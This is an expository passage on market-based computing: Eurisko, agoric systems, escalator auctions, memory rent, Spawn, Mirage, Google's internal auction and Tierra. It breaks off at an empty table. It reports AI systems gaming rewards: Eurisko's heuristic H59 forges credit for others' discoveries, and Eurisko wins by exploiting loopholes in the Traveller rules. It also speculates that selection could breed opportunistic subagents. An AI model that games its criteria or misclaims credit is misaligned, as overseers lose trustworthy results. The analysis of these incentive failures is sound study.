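| 20 | 690 | 30 |
| 30 | 990 | 0 |

The three heuristics can't get more computing time in total by passing all their money to one member. If two of them stop running at the start, the third can run for 90 steps, which is all that their combined 90 units can buy.

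The proof does not depend on what the heuristics do, how many there are or who pays whom, so it covers rings and conspiracies that the designer never thought of. Lenat, by contrast, had to adjust sets of heuristics by hand to deal with loops. The proof does require some protected code, because an agent that could edit its own balance could credit itself, as H59 did. That code only has to keep accounts and enforce ownership. It contains no standard for judging heuristics, so the heuristics that judge others can keep changing.

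Money also has to be conserved when agents are created. If the system gives each new copy a balance of 30, a ring can keep itself going by making copies. The starting money has to come from the parent or from another agent that chooses to invest.

### The external funder

If agents pay for computing and cannot create money, someone has to put money back into the market. Miller and Drexler called this party the external funder. Agents that meet the funder's criteria gain wealth, and so do the agents that supply them, so over time its criteria define the problem that the market solves. The conservation argument fails if the funder pays agents indiscriminately. If it returned the charges in equal shares, for example, the ring of three would get its 3 back at every step and never go broke.

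The funder is outside the market, so agents can't modify it, just as heuristics couldn't modify Lenat's meta-level. Unlike the meta-level, the funder pays only for final results and leaves intermediate judgments to the agents. In Miller and Drexler's sketch of a market-based Eurisko, a heuristic charges its users enough to cover its costs, plus a royalty for the heuristics that created it. Joint creators agree in advance how to divide the royalty. A heuristic that creates or backs others acts as an investor and loses its own money if nobody uses them.

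Lenat had been doing part of the funder's job by hand. While Eurisko designed fleets for the war game Traveller, he went through its results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding good ones. Eurisko's fleet won the American championship in 1981, and Lenat credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. The winning fleet included a tiny ship that opponents could hardly ever hit. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982) write in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that Eurisko had undervalued this ship, and that Lenat noticed its value one morning when a small lifeboat was the only survivor of a defeated fleet.

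In a larger system, one market can fund another by buying its services. When agents trade in real money, the funds ultimately come from people who pay for useful software.

### What conserved money does not prevent

Miller and Drexler pointed out that matter and energy are conserved in biology too. Yet biology is full of parasites, such as tapeworms, that live off their hosts. Conservation prevents agents from creating money from nothing, but a market also needs property rights to prevent them from taking it from each other.

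H59 shows why a market needs both conserved money and protected ownership records. In a market that paid royalties, H59's false signature would entitle it to part of the true creators' share. H59 would accumulate money even though the total amount stayed the same. To prevent this, the system would have to keep the record of ownership where H59 could not alter it.

Conservation also doesn't prevent an agent from deceiving a payer that has money. The ring of three needs only 3 per step from outside. If one member sells a worthless service for that price to an agent that earns 100 per step, the ring can survive indefinitely, and the buyer may hardly notice the loss. Miller and Drexler accepted that productive agents would sometimes support unproductive ones by mistake, but expected competition to correct this. It did not do so in Grefenstette's test of the bucket brigade. Rule R6 kept paying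 the useless rule R4 because a fixed formula set its payments and R6 could not withhold them. Competition helps only if buyers can check what they get and switch sellers, and checking takes computing time.

Miller and Drexler did not think a general rule could prevent fraud. To enforce one, the system would have to understand every promise one program makes to another and detect when a program breaks one. The one anti-fraud law they considered essential would stop sellers from using each other's trademarks. Buyers could then rely on reputations, perhaps with the help of agents that test products and sell the results.

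Kickbacks can also return if judges spend someone else's money, even though money is still conserved. If a judge invests 20 of its own money in a heuristic and gets 5 back as a kickback, the judge loses 15 and the heuristic gains 15, so together they gain nothing. If the judge invests 20 of the funder's money instead, the same kickback leaves the judge 5 richer and the heuristic 15 richer. A judge therefore has an incentive to choose good heuristics only when it spends its own money.

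The remaining weakness is the funder's criterion, since agents can earn real money by meeting it in ways the funder did not intend. Eurisko's success at Traveller illustrates this, although no money was involved. Its fleets improved by winning simulated battles under the published rules, and many of its best ideas exploited gaps in those rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect.

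Lenat welcomed these loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament, but a navy that paid for the same search would have received designs suited to the game's rules rather than to real combat. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made the tiny ship useless, but Eurisko won again. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One favored a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

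## Agoric open systems, with auctions for processor time and rent for memory (1988)

Conserved money limits how long an unproductive agent can keep running, but it does not determine the price of processor time or memory. Miller and Drexler worked out how to set those prices in two further papers, published in the same 1988 volume as their analysis of Eurisko. *Markets and Computation* describes the general design, which they called an agoric open system. "Open" means that the software comes from many authors, runs on machines with different owners and serves users with different goals. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) gives the procedures for selling processor time and renting memory.

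### Property rights for software

The agents in an agoric system are software objects, which can be as small as a lookup table or as large as a running database. Encapsulation protects each object's contents from the other objects.

In large programs, one part would often change shared data in a way that another part's programmer had not expected. Programmers adopted encapsulation, which gives each part its own protected data, so that they could plan their own part without knowing what everyone else was doing. Miller and Drexler saw this as computer science reinventing property rights. They compared it to Friedrich Hayek's argument for private property, that people can make the fullest use of what they know when they can count on others not to interfere with what they own.

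An agoric system protects communication in the same way. An agent can send messages to another only if it created that agent or received access from its own creator or from an agent that already had it. A simple agent then doesn't have to check whether each message is legitimate, because its creator can restrict access to trusted senders.

In this design, every block of memory and slice of processor time also has an owner, and each agent pays for what it uses. The cost of an inefficient agent therefore falls on that agent and its customers. If one person owns the machine and all the software, the money circulates and the owner gains only the information in the prices. The accounting also takes some computing time.

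These rules have to be part of the operating system or programming language. A secure language on an insecure system protects the agents written in it from one another, but any program outside the language can still alter their memory.

### Why equal turns reward extra processes

Many operating systems use a round-robin scheduler, which gives each process (a running program, or part of one) a turn on the processor. With four processes, each gets 25 percent of the time. If one of them starts three copies of itself, it and its copies together get four of every seven turns, or 57 percent of the time. Each of the other three processes drops from 25 to 14 percent.

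The creator pays nothing for the copies, so the other three processes gain by doing the same. Once all four have made copies, there are sixteen processes, each group again gets 25 percent of the processor's time, and the machine has to store and switch between four times as many processes. Miller and Drexler described the processor under such a scheduler as a commons, like a pasture where each herder gains by adding animals and everyone shares the damage from overgrazing.

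Giving tasks equal turns also ignores how urgent each one is. Selling each time slice to the highest bidder would solve both problems but create a new one.

### The escalator auction

A waiting process can't raise its bid, because it needs the processor to do so. If it bids 15 and the price stays at 20, it never runs and never learns it should bid more. Drexler and Miller compared this to auctioning wake-up pills to people who are asleep. An ordinary auction with rising bids has the same problem, since all the bidders would have to be running at once.

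Their solution was to make bids rise automatically. A process chooses an initial bid and an "escalator," which raises the bid at a fixed rate:

bid = initial bid + escalation rate × time waited

At the start of each time slice, a program called the auction house runs the process with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest bid. If the bids are 20, 18 and 11, the first process runs and pays 18. If it needs more time, it enters a new bid. The other two bids keep rising on what are called escalators. One escalator is stationary and keeps bids fixed, for tasks that are worth doing only when processor time is cheap.

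Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes a reason to guess what rivals will bid. If winners paid their own bids, a process that valued a slice of processor time at 20 would try to guess the next-highest bid and offer slightly more. In a second-price auction, its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it should bid 20. If it bids 25 and a rival bids 22, it pays 22 for something worth 20. If it bids 15 and the rival bids 18, it misses a slice it could have bought for 18.

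This reasoning applies better to fixed bids than to rising ones. A process on an escalator chooses the rate at which its bid rises, and its bid when it runs depends partly on how long it has waited. The rate mainly determines the process's share of the processor. Suppose the price is stable at P and a process re-enters with a bid of zero each time it runs. If its bid rises by R per slice, it takes P/R slices to reach the price, so it gets about R/P of the time. With a rate of 2 and a price of 20, it runs about once every ten slices.

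Multiplying that share by the price gives R. The process therefore spends about 2 per slice on average at any price, so its escalation rate works like a budget. If the price doubles to 40, the process still spends about 2 per slice on average but gets a twentieth of the slices.

When all processes bid this way, the price is roughly the sum of their rates. Ten processes with a rate of 2 produce a price of 20, and each gets a tenth of the time, just as under a round-robin scheduler. If one process then starts ten copies of itself, there are 20 processes and the price is 40. The process and its copies together get 55 percent of the time, and the other nine processes each drop from 10 to 5 percent. But the process and its copies now spend 22 per slice, compared with 2 before, and they can keep their share only as long as they have that much to spend.

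A cap on initial bids prevents starvation, in which a process waits forever. Without a cap, wealthy processes could keep entering above a waiting process Z. Suppose the cap is 10 and Z starts at zero on the fastest escalator, which rises by 2 per slice. After five slices, Z's bid passes 10. From then on, every newcomer starts below Z and can't overtake it, so Z waits only for the limited number of processes already ahead. The cap may be unnecessary if owners add processors whenever the price is high, because the price then can't keep rising.

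The cap also delays urgent work. At a price of 20, even a process that enters at the cap of 10 on the fastest escalator has to wait five slices. The guarantee covers only processes that can pay. If the highest bidder can't afford its bid, the auction house doesn't run it and instead enters its remaining money as a fixed bid on the stationary escalator, where it may never run.

Drexler and Miller wanted to prevent a process from forcing a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself. The auction they describe does not fully prevent this, because it checks whether the highest bidder can pay but not whether the second-highest can. A process with almost no money could therefore raise the price that the winner pays and lose only the small handling charge for entering a bid. Checking both bidders' accounts would prevent this.

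The auction house has to compare only the top bid on each escalator, so the procedure takes little computing time even with many bidders. The name reappeared in 2020, when Dan Finlay proposed an "Escalator Algorithm" for transaction fees on the Ethereum blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) describes it as an alternative to the fee mechanism EIP-1559.

An agent often needs other agents to do work for it. By default, it sends access to its own account with each request, and the agent doing the work takes its costs from that account. The working agent makes no profit or loss, so it gains nothing by running longer than necessary. The requesting agent can limit its spending by sending a separate account with a fixed sum instead, but the money may run out before the work is finished. Agents can also charge more than their costs.

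### Rent for memory

Agents rent memory from the machine's owner, whom Drexler and Miller called the landlord. The landlord gives space to the highest bidders until the next request no longer fits, and every tenant pays the price offered in that losing bid. Agents pay rent in advance, so they can't occupy memory they can't pay for. If no request may exceed 1 percent of the memory, at least 99 percent will be in use whenever there is enough demand.

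An agent that others use often can pay its rent from the fees it earns. An agent that is valuable but rarely used can charge its clients a retainer, a regular payment for remaining available. Drexler and Miller's example was an agent that holds plans for dealing with the next asteroid impact. The landlord evicts any agent that can't pay, by deleting it or forcing it to move to cheaper storage.

Eviction replaces garbage collection, in which ordinary systems find and delete data that no running program can still reach. An agent with no clients earns no fees or retainers, so it can't pay rent and eventually loses its memory. Eviction also solves a problem that arises when machines have different owners. Suppose that agents on three companies' machines refer to one another in a circle, but nobody else uses any of them. Each company can see that an outside agent refers to its own, so it can't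 tell that its agent is useless. One existing method moved all three agents to a single machine, where the circle would be visible, but this would expose one company's software to another. With rent, no one has to find the circle, because its agents have no outside income and eventually run out of money, as a ring of heuristics would in a market-based Eurisko.

Rent also lets agents decide how much they will pay to keep another agent available. In ordinary systems, a reference usually either keeps an object in memory unconditionally or does nothing to keep it there. In an agoric system, if three clients will each pay up to 12, or 36 in total, the agent they share can stay in memory at a rent of 30 but not at 40.

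An agent can also use the price of memory to decide whether to keep a stored answer. Suppose the answer would cost 5 to recompute and other agents ask for it once every five minutes. Storing it saves 1 per minute on average, so it is worth keeping if its rent is less than 1 per minute. If memory becomes scarce and the rent rises above that, an agent that follows this rule will delete the answer without instruction from a central memory manager.

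### How clients share a retainer

When several clients depend on the same agent, each would prefer that the others pay to keep it in memory. Competition tends to eliminate the clients that pay, because they have higher costs than competitors that use the agent without paying.

Splitting the rent equally doesn't work, even if nobody can refuse to pay. If three clients share a rent of 30, each pays 10. But if two of them route their requests through a middleman, the shared agent counts only two clients and charges each 15. The two behind the middleman then pay 7.5 each, while the third pays 15.

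Drexler and Miller's remedy, the dividend algorithm, turns retainers into investments. When the shared agent needs a fee F, each client estimates how many times it will use the agent in the future. If client j reports N(j) and the estimates add up to T, then:

1. Client j pays F × N(j)/T.
2. In return, it receives a dividend of F × N(j)/T² every time anyone uses the agent.
3. Whoever uses the agent pays a surcharge of F/T, which is just enough to cover all the dividends.

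If the estimates are correct, there will be T uses, and the surcharges will repay the whole fee. The effect is to divide the fee according to actual use. Drexler and Miller considered a client that will use the agent five times while the other clients use it five times in total. The fee is 10, and the others estimate their use correctly. The client's costs then depend on its own estimate as follows:

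| Client's estimate | Retainer | Surcharges, less its own dividends on them | Dividends from others' uses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 5.10 | 2.04 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 6.80 |

A client pays the least by estimating its use honestly. A client that reports zero pays no retainer, but it pays a surcharge of 2 on each of its five uses, so its total is twice what it would have paid with an honest estimate. A client that exaggerates pays too much of the retainer at the start and doesn't recover the difference. Clients also no longer gain by using a middleman, because each client's cost is proportional to its use.

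A client does best by reporting honestly only if the other clients' estimates are correct. If the others in this example reported half their actual use, the client's best estimate would be about 4.2 instead of 5. But this would lower its cost only from 4.44 to 4.38, and it would have to know how the others had misreported. In the basic version, the surcharge also keeps growing if an agent stays in use indefinitely, because each new retainer adds to the dividends. Drexler and Miller therefore let old dividends shrink over time, so that clients need to estimate their use only over a limited period.

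A more serious weakness is that the shared agent keeps the accounts. It could underreport uses and keep the surcharges, and *Incentive Engineering* acknowledges a direct financial incentive to do so. As protection, the paper proposes that agents use the same standard payment code and trust others that they can identify as using it. This part of the market therefore relies on trusted code as well as incentives.

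An agent may also lose its memory because money reaches it too slowly. If its clients can't pay a retainer, they ask their own clients for money, and so on until the request reaches an agent that can pay. When this takes longer than the landlord's notice period, the landlord may evict an agent that someone would have paid to keep. Drexler and Miller published code for these requests but had not run it, and they expected better designs to replace much of the memory system.

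### What prices are supposed to achieve

Miller and Drexler favored markets mainly because they thought no central scheduler could have enough information to allocate a large system's resources well. Each of the thousands of programmers involved knows what their own programs need and which compromises they can accept. Following Hayek, Miller and Drexler argued that prices let each agent act on its own knowledge while taking account of everyone else's needs.

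If an agent buys inputs for 12 and sells its output for 15, other agents value the output at 3 more than the best alternative use of the inputs. The agent doesn't need to know what those alternatives are, because the price already reflects other agents' bids. As long as the agent makes a profit, it adds value, as judged by the rest of the system.

*Markets and Computation* illustrates this with Enterprise, a system that Thomas Malone of MIT and others designed to assign tasks to computers on a network. The computers bid for tasks mainly by estimating how soon they could finish them, and there were no prices. Suppose a theorem prover and a fluid simulation are competing for the faster of two machines. The theorem prover has higher priority but would gain little from the faster machine, while the simulation would gain a great deal from its special hardware for array calculations. Enterprise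 would give the machine to the theorem prover. In a market, if the faster machine were worth an extra 5 to the theorem prover and an extra 50 to the simulation, the simulation could pay the theorem prover 10 for it, and both would be better off.

However, prices reflect value to the system's owner only to the extent that agents' wealth does. If the simulation had only 3 to spend, it could not buy the faster machine, no matter how important its results were to the owner. A rich agent could buy time for a trivial task. An agent's profit therefore measures its service to the owner well only if the agents that pay it also earned their money by serving the owner.

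Some evidence suggested that market participants need not be sophisticated. In laboratory auctions where people traded abstract tokens and could only make and accept offers, prices quickly approached the levels that economic theory predicts. In 1986, Spencer Star reported similar efficiency among programs with simple decision rules. But agents in an agoric system would also have to judge the quality of complicated services, which is much harder than trading identical tokens.

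### Failures that property rights don't prevent

Miller and Drexler acknowledged that their rules would not prevent three problems besides fraud: monopolies, economy-wide fluctuations such as depressions, and shortages of public goods. Encapsulation rules out theft, but detecting these three problems requires a much broader understanding of the market. To identify a monopoly, for example, the system would have to determine which agents belong to the same industry and which of their practices are anticompetitive. To measure a depression, it would have to combine information about transactions throughout the market.

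Miller and Drexler did not know how serious monopolies and fluctuations would be in a market of programs. They preferred to build such markets without special safeguards and observe what happened, which is reasonable for an experiment but risky for a system that people already rely on.

Encapsulation prevents agents from copying each other's methods, which is partly why monopolies arise. It lets an agent profit from a valuable method, but also lets it charge far more than its costs until a competitor develops something similar. Miller and Drexler expected knowledge to spread in the long run and competition to drive prices down toward the cost of computing.

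A public good benefits agents whether or not they pay for it, so too few of them contribute. Sometimes a seller can avoid the problem by changing what it sells. For example, buyers of knowledge can pass it on for free, so an agent can keep its knowledge private and charge for each answer instead. The dividend algorithm is another way to make users pay for something they share. But when there is no way to charge each user, Miller and Drexler considered the problem unsolvable within a market.

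Miller and Drexler discussed forcing agents to contribute, provided that each received benefits worth at least what it paid. This would require rules for estimating costs and benefits, and they thought those rules would also have to evolve. They were skeptical of letting agents vote on such matters. If every agent had one vote, agents would create huge numbers of otherwise useless copies of themselves to vote, much as processes multiply under a round-robin scheduler.

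### Firms inside the market

Running a market also takes computing time, because agents have to find sellers, negotiate, check quality and keep accounts. If this overhead is worth 1 per sale, it uses up half the value of a service worth 2, but only 0.1% of the value of a service worth 1,000. Drexler and Miller expected their memory system to have considerably more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, so they recommended it only for large, long-lived agents.

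Charging at random can reduce this overhead. A scheduler might buy processor time in bulk for thousands of tiny processes, check which one is running about once every 1,000 slices, and charge that process for 1,000 slices. Most processes pay nothing on most runs, but their average payments are correct.

Another option is to use the market less. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, which a firm can avoid by directing work internally. Miller and Drexler expected software to develop in the same way, into "islands of central direction in a sea of trade," with small agents combining into firms that use central planning inside but trade with one another.

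The members of such a firm still have to divide its income, and market prices no longer determine their shares. If they split it equally, the least active member does best, as in the example of two workers and an idle agent. Miller and Drexler expected the first rules for dividing income to be simple, perhaps no more flexible than the bucket brigade, and expected competition among firms to lead to better ones.

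Malone was more optimistic about the costs of software markets. Human traders spend a lot on contracts to protect themselves from people who would take advantage of them. He saw "no reason at all" why designers could not build programs that never take advantage of others, in which case markets might work better in software than in human society.

Miller and Drexler replied that this might be true of programs that don't evolve and come from a single author or team. In an open system, different authors would have conflicting interests and would write programs to pursue them. Miller and Drexler also cited systems like Eurisko, in which software may evolve under no constraint except success in the market. A system that assumes honest participants would therefore work only in limited settings, roughly within a single firm.

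An internal market that copies whichever agents earn the most can produce opportunistic agents, even if a single owner can write all the agents. Lenat had sole control of Eurisko, but its heuristic H59 still took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

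## Computing markets that were built and how their users bid (1988–2009)

Miller and Drexler described markets for computing resources but did not run one on a network of real machines. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center did so with Spawn, which sold processor time on idle workstations. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) calls it the first implementation of a distributed computational economy. Later systems let people bid for shared machines, and some bidders found ways to pay less than the designers intended.

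### Spawn's tree of sponsors

In Spawn, each idle workstation runs a program that auctions processor time in slices, which usually lasted 60 seconds in the experiments on real machines. The winner of each second-price auction gets the whole machine for one slice, and pays nothing if there are no other bidders. A task that needs more time can stay as long as it pays the going price. If it runs out of money, the system terminates it and can't restart it later.

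The buyers are large programs that split into many subtasks. Each subtask has a manager funded by the manager above it, called its sponsor. The top manager has a steady income, which the system's human administrators negotiate with its user. Every manager decides how much to keep and how to divide the rest among its subtasks, but it can't create or destroy money.

Suppose the top manager receives 8 units of currency per second and passes all of it down to the lowest subtasks. If a machine costs 1 unit per second, the program can run on eight machines. If the price rises to 2, it can run on only four. Subtasks of the same program can declare each other "friendly" so they don't drive up the price they pay.

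In Spawn, a subtask gets all its money from its sponsor and earns nothing by producing a good result, so its wealth reflects the sponsor's judgment. Managers could reward productive subtasks, but in the experiments they either funded all subtasks equally or favored those that got the most computing for their money. The experiments therefore tested whether a market could allocate computing time, and left credit assignment to the managers.

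### What funding bought

The test programs were Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average by running many independent random trials. They can split into any number of subtasks and use as much processor time as they can get. Running the market took about 10 percent of the machines' capacity with 60-second slices and 7.6 percent with 120-second slices.

If money works as a form of priority, each program's share of machine time should match its share of the funding. For the best-funded program in three of the tests, the two shares were fairly close:

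| Test | Share of funding | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 simulated machines, funding ratio 10:5:1 | 62.5% | 68% |
| 64 simulated machines, funding ratio 3:2:1 | 50% | 52% |
| 6 machines, new program joins two others, ratio 7:2:1 | 70% | about 60% |

Average prices were also as expected. With six machines and 6 cents entering the system per second, the price should be 1 cent per machine per second. The measured average was 0.98 cents, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In another test, a new program doubled the total funding, and the price doubled within a few auction rounds.

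Prices were less even in networks where each machine communicated with only four neighbors. Subtasks near the top of the tree had more money and tended to run near one another, which made their part of the network expensive. The differences disappeared when managers funded only the subtasks on the cheapest machines.

The price in a single auction was surprisingly unstable. Waldspurger and colleagues simulated three bidders whose bids rose by 1, 2 and 3 per round, as in Drexler and Miller's escalator auction. The price averaged 6, the sum of the three rates, but swung repeatedly between 3 and 8. The rule for breaking ties affected the size of the swings. They therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing each processor directly in proportion to funding, which would produce the intended shares with a steadier price and fewer messages. An auction on a single machine adds little if an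 administrator has already decided each program's share.

Spawn had no protection against users who forged currency or cheated other bidders.

### Agents that act on old information

The Xerox group had reason to look for unstable prices, because Huberman and Hogg had analyzed "computational ecologies," where many agents choose among shared resources without central control, in the 1988 volume that contained Miller and Drexler's papers. Suppose 100 agents share two identical machines and see how busy each one was ten seconds ago. If the first machine was busier, agents move to the second. They keep moving for ten seconds after the second has become busier, and then all start moving back.

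In the mathematical model, f is the fraction of agents using the first machine, α is the rate at which agents reconsider, and ρ is the probability that an agent reconsidering now will choose the first machine:

df/dt = α [ρ(f at time t − τ) − f]

The delay τ is the age of the agents' information. If the information is accurate and there is no delay, f settles where both machines are equally good. A long enough delay can make f oscillate or vary chaotically, and the machines then do less useful work.

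Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Agents can choose among strategies, such as using older or newer information, and a strategy gains users in proportion to the payoff its current users receive. In one calculation, 99 percent of the agents began with the same strategy, and f at first varied chaotically. As rewards spread the agents over 100 strategies, the agents stopped moving together and f became stable.

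The stability does not last, however. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (Youssefmir and Huberman, 1995) simulated 5,000 agents and found that calm periods alternated with sudden bursts of instability. Once the machines are equally good, every strategy earns the same reward, so rewards no longer maintain the mixture of strategies that keeps the system stable. The mixture drifts at random until the system becomes unstable, and rewards then have to restore the mixture. When agents switched strategies faster, the system recovered sooner but also became unstable more often.

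This is a particular danger for internal markets that copy successful agents, because the copies react to the same information in the same way. Spawn's designers likewise suspected that human markets are stable partly because people hold different opinions.

### Markets as a way of solving problems

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) introduced a method in which the programmer describes a problem as an artificial economy, and the trades made at prices where supply equals demand are the solution. In Wellman's example, two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo through a network with one shared, congested link. When they split the cost of the link according to use, their total cost was 1,143, above the minimum of 1,136, because each shipper paid the link's average cost, which was less than the extra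 cost its own cargo caused. Wellman then added agents that owned the links and charged for that extra cost, and the total cost fell to the minimum. The method assumes that agents accept prices as given, although the sole owner of a link could profit by charging more.

Suitable prices may not exist when agents need resources in combination. Wellman, Walsh and colleagues (2001), in *Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling*, give an example with two one-hour slots. One job needs both hours and is worth $3, while the other needs either hour and is worth $2. The best solution is to give both hours to the first job. But each hour must then cost at least $2 to keep the second job's agent from buying it, and the $4 total is more than the first job is worth. One way around this is to let agents make a single offer for a bundle.

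### Mirage and its users

Mirage auctioned bundles of time on 148 wireless sensors at Intel Research, where scientists tested software for sensor networks. In the four months after it opened in December 2004, it allocated 312,148 node-hours (a node-hour is one sensor for one hour) to 11 research projects, according to *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005).

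A Mirage user might bid for any 32 sensors for 8 hours at any time in the next two days. Every hour, Mirage ranked the bids by price per node-hour and fitted them one by one into the free time over the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid, in a virtual currency. Mirage returned this money to all users in fixed shares, which rewarded those who stayed away at busy times. It also taxed savings to discourage hoarding.

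The designers knew that users could gain by misstating how much they valued the sensors, and wanted to see how they would do it. At first, everyone could see all the current bids. When there was little competition, some users bid far less than their true values, and one often bid just 1 or 2. In theory, users would raise their bids if competitors appeared, but they actually bid once and perhaps changed the bid once, so a user who valued the time less could win.

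Users adopted a more damaging strategy before a conference deadline, when all 72 hours were full. Only one new hour became available each hour, so a 32-hour bid had to wait 32 hours for enough space. A 16-hour bid had to wait only 16 and would win regardless of price. Users kept shortening their requests to get ahead of one another, until winning bids were as short as two hours. This threatened to shut out experiments that needed longer runs.

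On March 29, 2005, Mirage began hiding current bids and extended the schedule to 104 hours, while still requiring each job to start within 72 hours. Short and long requests then became eligible at the same time, which ended the third strategy. The change also greatly reduced the first two.

Four days later, a user called U1 used what Ng and colleagues named an "auction sandwich attack." U1's rival, U2, wanted all 97 sensors of the main type. U1 wanted them too, but split the request into three bids:

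| User | Sensors | Hours | Bid | Bid per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| U1 | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| U1 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| U1 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Mirage ranked U1's bid for 40 sensors first. U2 and everyone else had asked for 97 sensors, so none of their requests fitted into those hours any more. U1 could predict this because past winning bids were still public. U1's two tiny bids then won the remaining 57 sensors. U1 paid 136 for all 97, or 0.35 per node-hour, about a third less than U2 had offered.

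Ng and colleagues suggested allowing each user only one bid at a time, or searching for the best combination of bids instead of accepting them in order. They knew of only one auction for bundles that both makes honest bidding the best strategy and finds the best allocation. Computing its results is impractical for large problems, and it would not stop users from waiting for a round with lower prices.

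### Bidding as work

Shneidman and colleagues, who included several of Mirage's designers, thought the biggest obstacles to computing markets were the difficulties of understanding and using them. A community has to state openly whose work it wants to favor. Users have to predict how much processor time, memory and disk space a job will need, often before they have ever run it. They also have to put a price on, say, four hours of processor time a week before a conference deadline. If this is too much trouble, they may prefer a simple queue, even if it allocates time less well. Shneidman and colleagues suggested that real money might at least make people take their bids seriously.

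Tycoon, which Lai, Huberman and Fine described at HP Labs in 2004, gives some of this work to software. Each user sets a budget, a deadline and a number of machines, such as $700 for 100 minutes on seven machines. A "parent agent" converts this to $1 per machine per minute and funds a "child agent" on each machine. If a child gets too little done for its cost, the parent shuts it down and starts another on a randomly chosen machine. The market only has to run auctions and keep accounts, so it can stay simple while users improve their agents. A central bank prevents counterfeiting by allowing only transfers between accounts.

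In a simulation with 100 users and ten machines, Lai and colleagues first let selfish users set their own priorities for free, and everyone chose the maximum. Under heavy load, the machines spent their time on tasks that missed their deadlines, and the value of the completed work fell to zero. When users had to pay for priority from a limited income, the value remained high. But the simulated users spent their money by a fixed formula, so they could not look for loopholes as Mirage's users did.

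### Google's internal auction

Google tested a market among its own engineering teams. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six experimental auctions over several months. The paper first appeared in 2009 (the 2025 date is for a copy posted online), and its newest references are from 2008, so the auctions probably took place around 2008.

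Teams received budget dollars and traded long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. A team could list several acceptable bundles and the most it would pay for any of them. The auction began at a reserve price for each resource and raised the price of any resource in excess demand. As prices changed, a program switched each team to its cheapest acceptable bundle, or withdrew its bid if all of them had become too expensive. When no shortages remained, all winners paid the same price per unit of each resource. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the auction took a few minutes to compute.

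Google set the reserve prices above cost in crowded clusters and at or below cost in underused ones. Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most successful offers to sell were for resources in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quotas at high prices and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have required too much engineering work. Google's managers didn't have to know which teams could move easily, but they chose the reserve prices, so some of the improvement came from central planning.

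In three successive auctions, the median gap between winning bids and final prices fell from 0.92 percent to 0.25 percent and then 0.09 percent. Teams had evidently learned to predict prices. A bid that closely follows the expected price is weak evidence of what the resource is worth to the bidder. Teams also became better at profiting from price differences between auctions. Stokely and colleagues write that this behavior led Google to redesign its budgeting to discourage hoarding and exaggerated requests.

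### From users to subagents

The bidders in Mirage and at Google wanted to finish experiments or run services. The currency was useful to them mainly because it bought machine time, although some Google teams also profited from trading quotas.

In an internal market that copies its wealthiest agents, selection could produce agents that exploit loopholes like Mirage's, even if no one designed them to. If agents varied at random in how they divided their bids, one that happened to bid as U1 did would get the same machine time for less, keep more money and be copied more often. How quickly this would happen is unknown, because none of these markets selected bidders by their earnings.

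Subagents would avoid some of the difficulties that human bidders had. Programs can revise their bids thousands of times without tiring, although faster reactions make delays in information more dangerous. Valuing resources could be harder for subagents than for people, because a subagent usually has to base its bid on what it expects to earn, whereas a scientist can decide how much an experiment matters before bidding.

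## Parasites and overgeneral rules in systems where payoff meant survival (1990–2002)

In the 1990s, two lines of research studied agents whose survival depended on the resources they captured. One was Tierra, built by the ecologist Thomas Ray at the University of Delaware, in which programs competed for processor time and memory but had no outside task. The other was classifier systems, in which rules competed for a reward that the system's owner attached to a task. Both produced agents that spread at the expense of the rest of the system, though neither was a full market.

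### Tierra's programs and their parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes programs that share memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote only the first program, the "ancestor," which has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, requests a free block of that length, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs independently.

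Tierra gives each program a turn on the processor. When memory is about 80 percent full, it starts deleting programs, usually the oldest, although programs that make many errors are deleted sooner. It also flips random bits, including about one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differ from their parents.

Tierra's round-robin scheduler gives each program processor time simply for existing. A program can't write to another's memory, but it can read and run the code there, so Tierra enforces only some of the property rights that Miller and Drexler proposed.

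The first parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The ancestor marks its copying code with the pattern 1100 and the end of its program with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions and makes an offspring that lacks the copying code. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it searches a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory for the missing code and, if it finds the code in a neighbor, runs it there. The ancestor needs 839 steps for its first copy, about ten for each instruction copied, so the parasite saves roughly 350 steps by being shorter.

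The parasite runs its neighbor's code on its own processor time, so it doesn't slow the neighbor down. It harms the neighbor only by filling memory with its offspring faster. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Other programs evolved in response, over about a billion executed instructions:

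| Length | Program | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
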